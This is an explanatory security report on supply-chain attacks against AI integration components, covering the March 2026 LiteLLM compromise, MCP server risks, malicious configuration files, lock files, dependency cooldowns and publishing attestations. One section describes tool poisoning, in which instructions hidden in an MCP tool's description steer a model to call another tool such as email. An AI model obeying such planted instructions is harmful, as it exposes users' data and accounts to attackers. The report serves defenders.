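# Supply-Chain Attacks on AI Integration Components: Libraries, MCP Servers and Configuration Files

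## The software around a model and what each part can reach

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To answer email, search a database or change a file, it needs other software and files around it, such as a library that sends requests to the company hosting the model, a server that opens a mailbox, or a file of standing instructions. These are integration components, meaning software or files that connect a model to data, tools, credentials or other programs. An agent is a model-driven program that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Few organisations write all of these parts themselves. They download most of them, so anyone who supplies a part, or breaks into a supplier's account, can affect every system that uses it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or files they obtain from someone else.

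Supply-chain attacks are older than language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals using them against AI software by hiding harmful code in popular integration libraries and distributing tampered configuration files. The report draws partly on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, including the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to many model providers.

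Protecting an AI system, or judging whether someone else has protected it, starts with listing its parts and what each can reach. Making that list requires some knowledge of how software gets onto a machine and what it can do there.

### Packages, pipelines and credentials

Programmers share code as packages, which a tool can install with one command. The tool downloads each package from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. It then downloads the packages that package depends on, and the packages those depend on in turn. A package installed because another package depends on it is called a transitive dependency. A developer may choose five packages and end up with many times that number, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of.

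A package can run code at two moments, one of which is installation. JavaScript packages may include install scripts, and for years npm automatically ran them for any package in the dependency tree, as Durnas explains in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the end of that default. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm skips these scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. It records the approvals in the project's package file, where colleagues can review them.

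The other time a library's code can run is when the application loads it. No install setting can prevent this, because running that code is the reason for installing the library. An attacker can add hidden harmful code to a working library, making it a trojanized library. npm's new default doesn't stop the attack if the harmful code is in the part that the application loads.

A loaded library runs in the application's process. The operating system normally gives a process the rights of the user account that started it, and ordinary Python and JavaScript programs do not divide those rights among their libraries. A library that formats dates can therefore read the same files and credentials as the code that handles payments. Credentials are strings that prove a right to use a service, such as a model provider's API key, a database password or an access token for a mailbox. Programs often receive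 them as environment variables, which are named values that a process gets when it starts and that every library in the process can read. According to LiteLLM, its harmful releases searched for environment variables, SSH keys (which open remote machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords.

Packages also run before an application reaches its users, in the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. The pipeline often reinstalls the dependencies for each change, and it holds some of a company's most powerful credentials. These may include a cloud key for replacing the live application and, if the team releases its own packages, a publishing token, which lets its holder upload releases to a registry. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the criminals behind the March 2026 campaign took cloud keys and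 GitHub tokens directly from build environments. A stolen publishing token is more useful to attackers than most secrets because they can use it to release malicious versions of the victim's packages and attack whoever installs them.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Model providers differ in their request formats, prices and outages. An LLM gateway sends requests to several providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM is a gateway that can run as a Python library inside a single application, or as a self-hosted server that gives many applications one address for more than 100 providers. The server gives each person, team or project a virtual key with its own permitted models, budget and rate limit. It checks the virtual key, then forwards the request with the provider's real key.

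This arrangement improves security because applications no longer each need a copy of the provider's key, which could leak. They hold only virtual keys, which an administrator can limit and cancel one by one. However, the original keys are now stored together in one place. The same server can also manage access to MCP tools, so it may hold credentials for those too.

Encryption protects stored provider keys from a thief who copies the database, but not from harmful code inside the running gateway, because the gateway can decrypt them. A service that only has to recognise a key can store a hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. A gateway has to send the provider's key to the provider, so it must be able to recover the key. LLM Gateway, another product of this kind, therefore encrypts stored provider keys with a standard cipher instead of hashing them.

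A secret manager has the same limit. LiteLLM advises operators to keep provider credentials and the gateway's master key in one, not in settings files. This is sound advice, but the gateway must still fetch the keys to work. For a simple set-up without a database, LiteLLM shows operators passing both the provider key and the master key as environment variables. The gateway also handles more than keys. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, that a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request, and so of every prompt and reply.

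### How MCP connects a model to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, its main development kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes. That count includes each time an automated system reinstalls a kit, so it is a better measure of activity than of the number of users.

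The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a client for each server to manage the connection to it. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own laptop. The host starts a local server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output ("stdio"). A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the host reaches it over the web, usually with an access token.

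An exchange goes like this:

1. The host reads its settings, which give a start command for each local server and an address for each remote one. It starts or contacts the server, and may ask which protocol versions and features the server supports.
2. The client requests the list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts.
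3. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one collection and makes it available to the model.
4. The model produces a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The host intercepts the call, may ask the user to confirm it, and passes it to the right server.
5. The server does the work and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it.

The list of tools can change later. A client can subscribe to change notices or request the list again when its stored copy expires, which takes five minutes in the documentation's example. Security papers from before July 2026 describe an opening handshake and a continuing session. The current version of the protocol has dropped both, but a model still learns about tools from text the server supplies.

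The model never contacts a server directly, so the host has a chance to stop a bad call. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Model Context Protocol (MCP) security, describes human approval at this point as the main and often the only defence against harmful actions by agents. Under the protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call. In standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. A buyer therefore has to find out whether a particular host lets a human refuse calls.

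Isolation between servers has a similar gap. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for keeping them apart. This separation covers only the messages the host sends. A local server can open files without any message from the host, because it is an ordinary program that may have the same privileges as the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A remote server does not have this access to the user's machine, but it receives whatever the host sends. Its operator can also rewrite the tool descriptions at any time, whereas a local server changes through a package update, as Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different*.

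### Code, text and settings

A component can do harm through code that runs, text that steers a model, or settings that change what another program does. Some components can do harm in all three ways, but a defender has to check for each separately.

Harmful code in a library, an install script or a local MCP server has the permissions of the process that runs it. The attack doesn't involve the model, so a better-behaved model gives no protection. A confirmation box in the chat window doesn't help either, because code that reads a key file directly makes no tool call for anyone to confirm.

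In tool poisoning, an attacker places harmful instructions in a tool's description or metadata, which the model reads. The server's program itself may be faultless. Yang and colleagues observe that the model takes in the description as trusted context. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, add that the input schema also has description fields, which can carry any text. A well-built host can restrict the tools on offer and block a call, so Shen and colleagues overstate the problem when they call tool selection "driven entirely by natural language". Still, the host presents tools from every server to the same model, so an attacker can use a calendar tool's description to tell the model to call the email tool. The attacker gains access to whatever the agent's tools can reach, but only if the model follows the instructions and the host allows the call.

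A settings file can do damage even if it contains no code and no text addressed to a model. LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* file lists models along with settings such as the address for requests. If an attacker replaces that address with their own, an unmodified gateway will send them the company's prompts and the key it uses for that model. The commands that MCP hosts use to start local servers are a similar weak point. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide lists a malicious start command among the ways to attack a user's machine. An earlier Model Context Protocol proposal had warned that "one-click" installation could run such a command without the user seeing it. The guide now requires hosts with that feature to show the whole command and wait for approval.

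A settings file can also cause code to run. Socket, a security company, describes how a settings file inside a package fetched through Git could make npm run another program in place of Git. This worked even for users who had turned off install scripts. npm 12 prevents it by refusing Git dependencies unless the user allows them.

A tool that looks for known malicious code will miss a malicious instruction written in plain English, and a reviewer looking for odd instructions may miss a changed web address. Yang and colleagues therefore built a scanner that uses fixed rules to find known software flaws and a language model to examine tool descriptions and skills. They are promoting their own product, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

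### An email assistant and its inventory

A hypothetical company of fifteen people uses an assistant to answer customers' email. The assistant is a Python program that runs on a rented cloud machine and reaches two model providers through a gateway library. It is also an MCP host, and starts a local email MCP server that holds an access token for the shared mailbox. The company has added one agent skill, an installable folder of instructions for a task, often with scripts. This skill is for refund requests and includes a script that looks up orders in the company's database.

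A single developer maintains all this on a laptop with a coding agent, which writes and runs software. When the developer opens the project, the coding agent reads an instruction file, which it treats as standing guidance. It also reads project configuration files, which set how an editor or agent behaves and sometimes include commands to run.

| Part | Who supplies it | When it runs or takes effect | Whose permissions it has | Secrets it can read |
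|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway library | An open-source project, through PyPI | When the assistant starts, and at each model request | The assistant's account on the cloud machine | Both provider keys, the database password and anything else in the assistant's process |
| The library's transitive dependencies | Many separate maintainers, through PyPI | Whenever the gateway library loads them | The same account | The same secrets |
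| Email MCP server | An outside developer, through npm | From the moment the assistant starts it | The same account, unless the company isolates it, plus the mailbox token's rights | The mailbox token, and any secret in a file that the account can open |
| The email server's tool descriptions | The same outside developer | When the model reads them | None of their own; they act through the assistant's tools | Whatever the model has in its context or can fetch with a tool |
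| Refund skill | A stranger, through a public marketplace | Text: when the model reads it. Script: when the assistant runs it | Text: the assistant's tools. Script: the assistant's account | The database password, and whatever else the account can open |
| Coding agent | A software company | While the developer works | The developer's account on the laptop | SSH keys, the GitHub token, the cloud login |
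| Project configuration and instruction files | Anyone whose change gets into the project | When the developer opens the project or starts the agent | The developer's account, through the editor or agent | The same secrets as the coding agent |
| Build pipeline | A hosting service, with build steps from other suppliers | At each change to the code | The pipeline's own account | The key that deploys the assistant, and any secrets its tests use |

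The access listed in the last column depends on where a part runs and has little to do with what the part needs. The gateway library needs only two provider keys, but it can also read the database password because both are in the same process. The refund script needs only the database, but its account can open much else. Google Threat Intelligence Group made the same point about skills for OpenClaw, an agent with extensive access to its user's computer, where a skill could run code, download more programs and send out local data. Even with only the access its job requires, an email server can do serious harm by copying each message to a stranger, as the npm package postmark-mcp did in 2025.

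The lower rows are the easiest to forget because the coding agent, its files and the pipeline aren't part of the product customers use. But the laptop and the pipeline hold credentials that would let an attacker replace the entire product.

The table would change if the company ran LiteLLM as a separate gateway server instead of a library. LiteLLM recommends the library for cases like this one, where one Python application sends the requests and nobody needs virtual keys or shared logs. With the gateway, the assistant's process would hold one virtual key with a spending limit, and the provider keys would move to a machine that runs neither the skill nor the email server. The company would have to maintain that extra machine and a database, which LiteLLM needs to enforce budgets.

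For a real system, most of the first column can be filled in from existing files. A lock file lists the libraries, including transitive ones, with their exact versions and cryptographic hashes. The host's settings list the MCP servers, and the pipeline's settings list its secrets. Permissions are harder to establish because an access token has its own rights in addition to the account's. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, whose users grant it blanket access to act for them, so its tools may read and write in both private and public projects. For the email assistant, the entry should record whether the mailbox token can only read and send messages or can also delete them and change forwarding rules.

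The inventory also goes out of date. The NSA describes a simple weather server that a team deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to handle sensitive data. It also warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval. Each row needs review whenever the component it describes gets an update, a new token or a new use.

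## Choosing and updating integration libraries

The developer of the email assistant can add a gateway library with one install command. If the command contains only the library's name, the install tool determines which registry to use, which version to install and how new that version may be. Some of the package's code may run before the developer has read any of it.

### Is this the right package?

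Anyone can upload a package to PyPI or npm under a name that nobody has taken. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026) about the attacks on LiteLLM and on Telnyx, a library for a communications service. Most of the malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, some with names that differ from a popular package's name by a single typo.

A lookalike name can also be a plausible variation on the real one. JFrog's *GhostClaw Unmasked* describes an npm package, @openclaw-ai/openclawai, that posed as an installer for the OpenClaw agent. Its install script reinstalled the package for the whole machine, which created an "openclaw" command that started the malware when run. npm 12 skips install scripts by default, but anyone who installed the package machine-wide, as people often do with command-line programs, would still have received the command.

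The safest place to get a package's exact name is the project's own documentation. A tidy registry page is weak evidence that a package is legitimate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that, according to Amazon, generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like.

A coding assistant may also write an install command for a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. When the researchers ran some of the prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. Those models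 are now at least two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current coding agents. An agent can also look up a name before installing it. That catches a package nobody has created, but not one that an attacker has registered, so the developer still has to check which project the package belongs to.

An installer that searches two registries can fetch the wrong package even when the name is correct. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept a package called torchtriton on its own server for its test builds. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI. For several days, people who installed the test builds with pip, Python's standard installer, got the attacker's copy.

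None of these checks helps when an attacker can publish new versions of a genuine package. Attackers did this in 2024 to Ultralytics, an AI library for Python, through a weakness in its build pipeline. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) compares that case with the much larger attack of March 2026.

### How attackers came to publish LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise began with an attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, which checks software for known vulnerabilities and runs in the build pipelines of thousands of projects. In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a badly configured step in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that the company did not replace them all at once and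 that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

On 19 March TeamPCP, the criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, used credentials that still worked to tamper with trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. Each version of the add-on has a tag, a label that its owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to code that stole credentials. Pipelines that used one of those tags ran the malicious code and then the real scan, which printed its normal results. The group also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

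A scanner needs broad read access to do its job, so a compromised one can steal a lot. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses in their pipeline. It fetched the Trivy scanner without specifying a version, kept publishing credentials as long-lived secrets in environment variables, and ran all its steps in one shared environment. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could reach, including the PyPI publishing credentials, production database addresses and keys for many model providers.

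The link to TeamPCP is strong because the malware in Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS, another scanner the group hit on 23 March, contained the same public key for encrypting stolen data. How the group got LiteLLM's publishing token is less certain. Snyk writes that the tampered add-on, trivy-action, took it from a GitHub pipeline, but Boost Security found no use of that add-on in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. LiteLLM's scanning job ran on another service, CircleCI, and installed the clean Trivy 0.69.3 in every run that Boost Security sampled between 19 and 24 March. Boost Security thinks it more likely that a developer or another job fetched the poisoned program some other way. LiteLLM's explanation that Trivy was the source is still the best available, but nobody has published the log that would prove it.

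### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, with no matching release on the project's GitHub page. They hid the harmful code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that file. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* points out that a developer who used LiteLLM only to send requests from an application would not have triggered it.

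Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, with the same code and a new file named litellm_init.pth. Whenever Python starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for files ending in ".pth". These files mainly list other places where Python should look for code, but they can also contain a line for Python to execute. The attackers used that line to launch their malware, so it ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, including background helpers for a code editor and programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

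In version 1.82.8, the malware runs when the next Python process starts, because the pip process that copies its .pth file into place is already running. In a build pipeline that may be seconds later, so PyPI and FutureSearch are nearly right about this version when they describe the malware as running on installation. Python's developers have long known the risk of letting .pth files run code at startup. According to Trend Micro, they have kept the feature because legitimate packages depend on it, and recent versions of Python skip .pth files only if they are hidden, and this one was not.

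The malware collected the credentials listed earlier and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run applications together, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, ran into the problem within minutes. At 10:58 the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on his laptop, and the server's installer fetched LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running.

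McMahon investigated with the coding agent Claude Code. According to the transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the agent first blamed a runaway session of its own and said the suspicious command was "not malware". It found the .pth file at 11:40, after McMahon pressed it to keep looking. Trend Micro judges that without the error, the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

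During an attack, a project's own GitHub page may be under the attackers' control and may mislead users who check it for news. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, someone posted a public warning on the project's page at 11:48. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to close the warning at 12:49. They also buried the warning in automated replies. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments were stock phrases such as "Thanks for the tip!"

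### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, and the sources can be compared on a single timeline.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload 1.82.7 | LiteLLM |
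| 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 | FutureSearch |
| About 11:19 | Quarantine, if the exposure lasted 40 minutes | LiteLLM |
| 11:25 | Quarantine | FutureSearch's download analysis |
| 11:58 | McMahon downloads 1.82.8 from PyPI again and reports it | FutureSearch's transcript |
| About 13:11 | Quarantine, 2 hours 32 minutes after the first upload | PyPI |
| About 13:38 | Quarantine | Snyk |
| 15:27 | Deletion of both versions | Snyk |

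McMahon's second download settles most of the disagreement about when PyPI quarantined the package. To confirm the finding, McMahon downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI again in an isolated container, and the malicious file was there. This was 79 minutes after the first upload, so PyPI cannot have quarantined the package after 40 minutes, or at 11:25 as FutureSearch's own later analysis states. PyPI also records that it received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counted from 10:39, that is 11:58, the minute of McMahon's email. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that report.

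PyPI's figure is therefore the one to use, and LiteLLM's is too low by a factor of almost four. A team relying on LiteLLM's figure could conclude that a machine that had installed the package at noon was safe. LiteLLM is more cautious in its instructions, where it tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

Some machines remained at risk even after that. Install tools keep copies of what they download, so FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) advised users to clear those copies to prevent a later install from bringing the bad version back. Corgea (2026) notes that the .pth file could also keep running for as long as it stayed on the disk.

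Attackers used the same method on the Telnyx library. PyPI traces both compromises to publishing credentials exposed through Trivy. The malicious Telnyx releases stayed available longer, for 3 hours 42 minutes. Neither library comes from a model provider, but a team that uses a provider's own library could still have installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package.

### Which version?

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions in the 152 minutes they were available, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so roughly 46% of installs during the attack took whatever version was newest.

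That percentage depends on the normal download rate. Snyk puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, which would lower the share to 33%. Traffic on a Tuesday morning may also differ from the weekly average. A fair estimate is between a third and a half of installs. The share of users may be different, since one busy pipeline may install the same library hundreds of times a day.

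Developers can restrict the version in several ways. They can set a minimum, which leaves the tool free to choose anything newer. They can add a maximum, or pin the package, which means naming one exact version. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version:

- 283 set no limit.
- 1,388 set only a minimum.
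- 383 set a maximum that was too high to exclude the bad versions.

These packages leave the range open because two libraries that required different exact versions of the same dependency could not work in the same application. The developer of the final application can instead fix the exact versions in a lock file. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match the one recorded there. PyPI warns that the output of the common command "pip freeze" isn't a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

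A lock file made before 24 March kept LiteLLM's malicious versions out of any build that used it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway as a server, was also unaffected because its build pins its dependencies. The company did not pin Trivy in its own security scanning, and it believes the attack got in there.

Pinning a tag isn't enough for pipeline add-ons like trivy-action, because attackers can move tags, as TeamPCP did. PyPI recommends pinning the commit hash instead. Git computes this identifier from the code itself, so an attacker can't make the same hash point to different code.

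A lock file or a pin may not control every install, as happened on McMahon's laptop. The company's project there used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and set a maximum version that excluded the malicious ones. But Cursor started the MCP server with uvx, a command that builds a separate environment for a tool and runs it, and uvx installed the newest version of LiteLLM regardless of the project's maximum. For the email assistant, the developer would need to check the start command of every MCP server as well as the main program's lock file.

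A lock file can also record a malicious release if a developer creates or refreshes it at the wrong time. A lock file made at noon on 24 March would have recorded LiteLLM 1.82.8 and the correct hash of the malicious package. Every later install from that file would have requested the same package. Snyk explains that hash checks would have passed because the attackers published through the normal channel with valid credentials. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so it can't show whether the file was safe then. After PyPI deleted the release, an install from PyPI would have failed, but one that used a stored copy could still have succeeded.

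Lock files also need regular updates. A team that never updates its lock file avoids new malicious releases but keeps every vulnerability in the versions it has locked. At each update, the team has to decide again how much to trust the newest releases.

### When to update

A dependency cooldown is a rule against installing package versions published within the last few days. PyPI's example is three days, which is about 28 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM releases were available and 19 times as long as the Telnyx ones. Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked both sets of releases.

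PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine so that it covers every install. The Python installer uv calls this setting "exclude-newer", and PyPI announced an equivalent in pip 26.1, "uploaded-prior-to". A machine-wide setting would have helped McMahon, because uvx, which is part of uv, fetched a version that was six minutes old. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff said that LiteLLM would adopt a cooldown for packages in its own pipeline. LiteLLM's users needed a cooldown again in October 2026, when another release was compromised, as Jensen and Wang describe in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

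A cooldown also delays security fixes. When a project publishes a fix, attackers can study the change to find the flaw, then look for people who haven't upgraded. LiteLLM warns that AI agents now let attackers do this almost immediately. The company plans to distribute its most serious fixes privately at first, so that organisations can upgrade before the public release. This would help those with access to the private registry, but once a fix was public, everyone else would still have to upgrade before attackers exploited the flaw.

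A cooldown therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. A developer can also turn off the cooldown for one command and name the exact version that contains the fix, but the exemption covers the whole command, so it may also install brand-new versions of that package's dependencies. It is safer to update only the flawed package's entry in the lock file.

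Another objection is that if everyone waits, nobody will discover the malware. The LiteLLM attack gives this some support, because McMahon found the malware by accident on a machine that had installed the release minutes after its upload. If every user had waited three days, the .pth file might have stayed on PyPI until the third day and then crashed many machines at once.

But the argument assumes that victims find most malware, when much of it is found by people who examine new releases without using them. PyPI relies on security researchers who regularly scan packages and report malware. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. Security companies have a commercial reason to look first, and they can still download a package to study it while their customers wait. A universal cooldown would lose some accidental discoveries and might slow detection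 of malware that scanners miss, but it would reduce the number of people harmed in the hours before a scanner or researcher reports a problem. Judging by the download figures, we are a long way from everyone waiting.

Cooldowns do little against malware that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers published from August 2023 onwards. Extending a three-day delay would catch a few more attacks but leave more known flaws unfixed. Three days suits attacks like those on LiteLLM and Telnyx, which are popular packages that many people watch.

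A reasonable setup for the email assistant is a lock file, a machine-wide cooldown of three days, and a service that watches for security fixes and proposes them at once. The developer should review changes to the lock file before accepting them, and look more closely at any new package that nobody asked for or any release that is only hours old.

### What runs, and when?

Many npm attacks use install scripts. Shai-Hulud, a family of worms, runs from a script during installation, before any of the application's own code, then steals credentials and uses them to spread (Trent, 2026, *The Developer Is the New Perimeter*). These attacks were still happening in autumn 2026, when The Hacker News reported the worm in version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package (*Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). npm 12 protects better against this method because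 it doesn't run install scripts without permission.

Python packages can also run code during installation if pip has to build them from source. A developer can avoid this by accepting only prebuilt packages, known as wheels. This would not have blocked LiteLLM 1.82.8, which came as a wheel and whose .pth file needed no build step.

In September 2026 attackers went further by tying their malware to an agent's ordinary work. MemTensor makes MemOS, open-source software that gives agents a memory. Its plugin for OpenClaw recalls relevant memories before the agent starts on a request and saves new messages afterwards, according to MemTensor's *MemOS Cloud OpenClaw Plugin* (2026). On 23 September, attackers published three malicious versions of the plugin on npm, 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25. The versions in between, 0.1.22 and 0.1.24, were clean. The attackers also published a malicious version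 of MemTensor's Python package, MemoryOS 2.0.34.

The plugin had no malicious install script, according to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The malware started when OpenClaw's main process started, and again each time the agent recalled a memory. The security company StepSecurity found that the plugin gave the malware all the environment variables of the process, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). During a recall, the plugin also passed on the text of the user's prompt. The Python version started its malware as soon as an application imported the library.

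Blocking every install script in npm 12 would not have protected a user, because installation would have looked normal and the theft would have begun when the agent used the plugin for its intended purpose. The two-stage timing also defeats a test in which a developer installs a package, watches for strange behaviour and then approves it.

| Malicious release | What starts the harmful code | Does blocking install scripts stop it? |
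|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud packages on npm | A script during installation | Yes |
| The OpenClaw lookalike | The "openclaw" command | Not if the user chose a machine-wide install and runs the command |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Importing the proxy server | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Any start of Python in that environment | No |
| MemoryOS 2.0.34 | Importing the library | No |
| MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin | Starting OpenClaw, or recalling a memory | No |

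Restricting which versions could be installed would have protected users more. MemTensor's recommended install command asked for the latest version of the plugin, so anyone who ran it while the latest version was malicious got that version. A lock file from the day before would have kept the clean version, 0.1.20. A cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases, would also have worked, at least at first. By 林's account, the malicious releases appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, and the security company Socket published Zanki's (2026) warning, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, at 09:16 the same morning.

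However, The Hacker News reported that the malicious npm versions were still available for download after PyPI had quarantined the Python package. A cooldown only delays installation, so if the registry hasn't removed a malicious release by the end of the waiting period, the install tool will accept it. The developer therefore also needs to follow security warnings and block the versions they name.

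Automatic inspection can catch some of these triggers before the code runs. A scanner can flag a new .pth file that launches another program, but as of March 2026 Snyk knew of no widely used pip add-on that made this check. A reviewer might ask why a small JavaScript plugin that calls a web service had acquired a hidden folder containing a compiled program. Such checks depend on comparing the new release with the old one, which a busy developer updating dozens of packages at a time will rarely do by hand.

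## Verifying who published a release

A developer who has no time to compare each release with the last can instead check whether it came from the people who normally publish the package. This check would have exposed the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI with a stolen publishing token. It would not have caught another malicious version, 1.107.0, that October, because LiteLLM's own build pipeline produced and signed it.

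### What each proof establishes

A publisher creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly this file. A hash in a lock file proves less, because anyone can compute a hash.

The user also needs the right public key. LiteLLM signs its Docker images with Cosign, and *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes two ways to check them, fetching the public key either by commit hash or by release tag. The tag is easier to read, but an attacker who could move it could supply a false key to match a false signature.

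An attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. For a package, it usually lists the source repository, the commit and the workflow, the file of instructions that the build pipeline followed. npm automatically attaches an attestation to packages published through Trusted Publishing. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, calls the attestation "cryptographic proof" of the package's source and build environment. With this record, users can spot a package that an attacker built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen token.

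With Trusted Publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The project no longer has to store a publishing token that works for months.

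All three are evidence of where a release came from, but they don't show that the code is harmless or that the publisher still controls its own accounts. Several attacks in 2026 exploited this.

In May, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for attestations, traces the attack to a workflow that ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the main repository's permissions. That code altered a cache of downloaded packages that TanStack's release workflow later used. The attackers' code then ran inside the release workflow, took the identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm. The token's short life did not prevent this, because the code was already running when GitHub issued it.

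On 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm. They added a fake release workflow to short-lived branches (side copies of the code). According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the packages had valid attestations and npm accepted them. Red Hat's protections on the main branch didn't stop the attack because the attackers never touched that branch.

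A stricter Trusted Publishing setting can prevent some attacks from side branches. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes an optional field for the name of a GitHub "environment", which many maintainers leave blank. A project can attach rules to the environment, for instance that only the main branch may use it. Filling in the field takes about five minutes per package. This setting would not stop someone who can change the main branch or the environment's rules.

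### Repository names that changed hands

Bloom Security also found a flaw in Trusted Publishing on npm. Zorz (2026) describes the company's findings and GitHub's reply in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.

npm identified the permitted repository only by its name, in the form "owner/repository". GitHub also gives every owner and repository a permanent number, which stays the same after a rename or a transfer. It included both numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name became free. Someone else could create a repository under that name, with a workflow file of the expected name, and npm would let it publish the package.

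Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package and repositories that its researchers controlled. The release received a valid attestation for the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the old name, so a user who compared the release with an earlier one by name alone would have missed the change in the permanent numbers.

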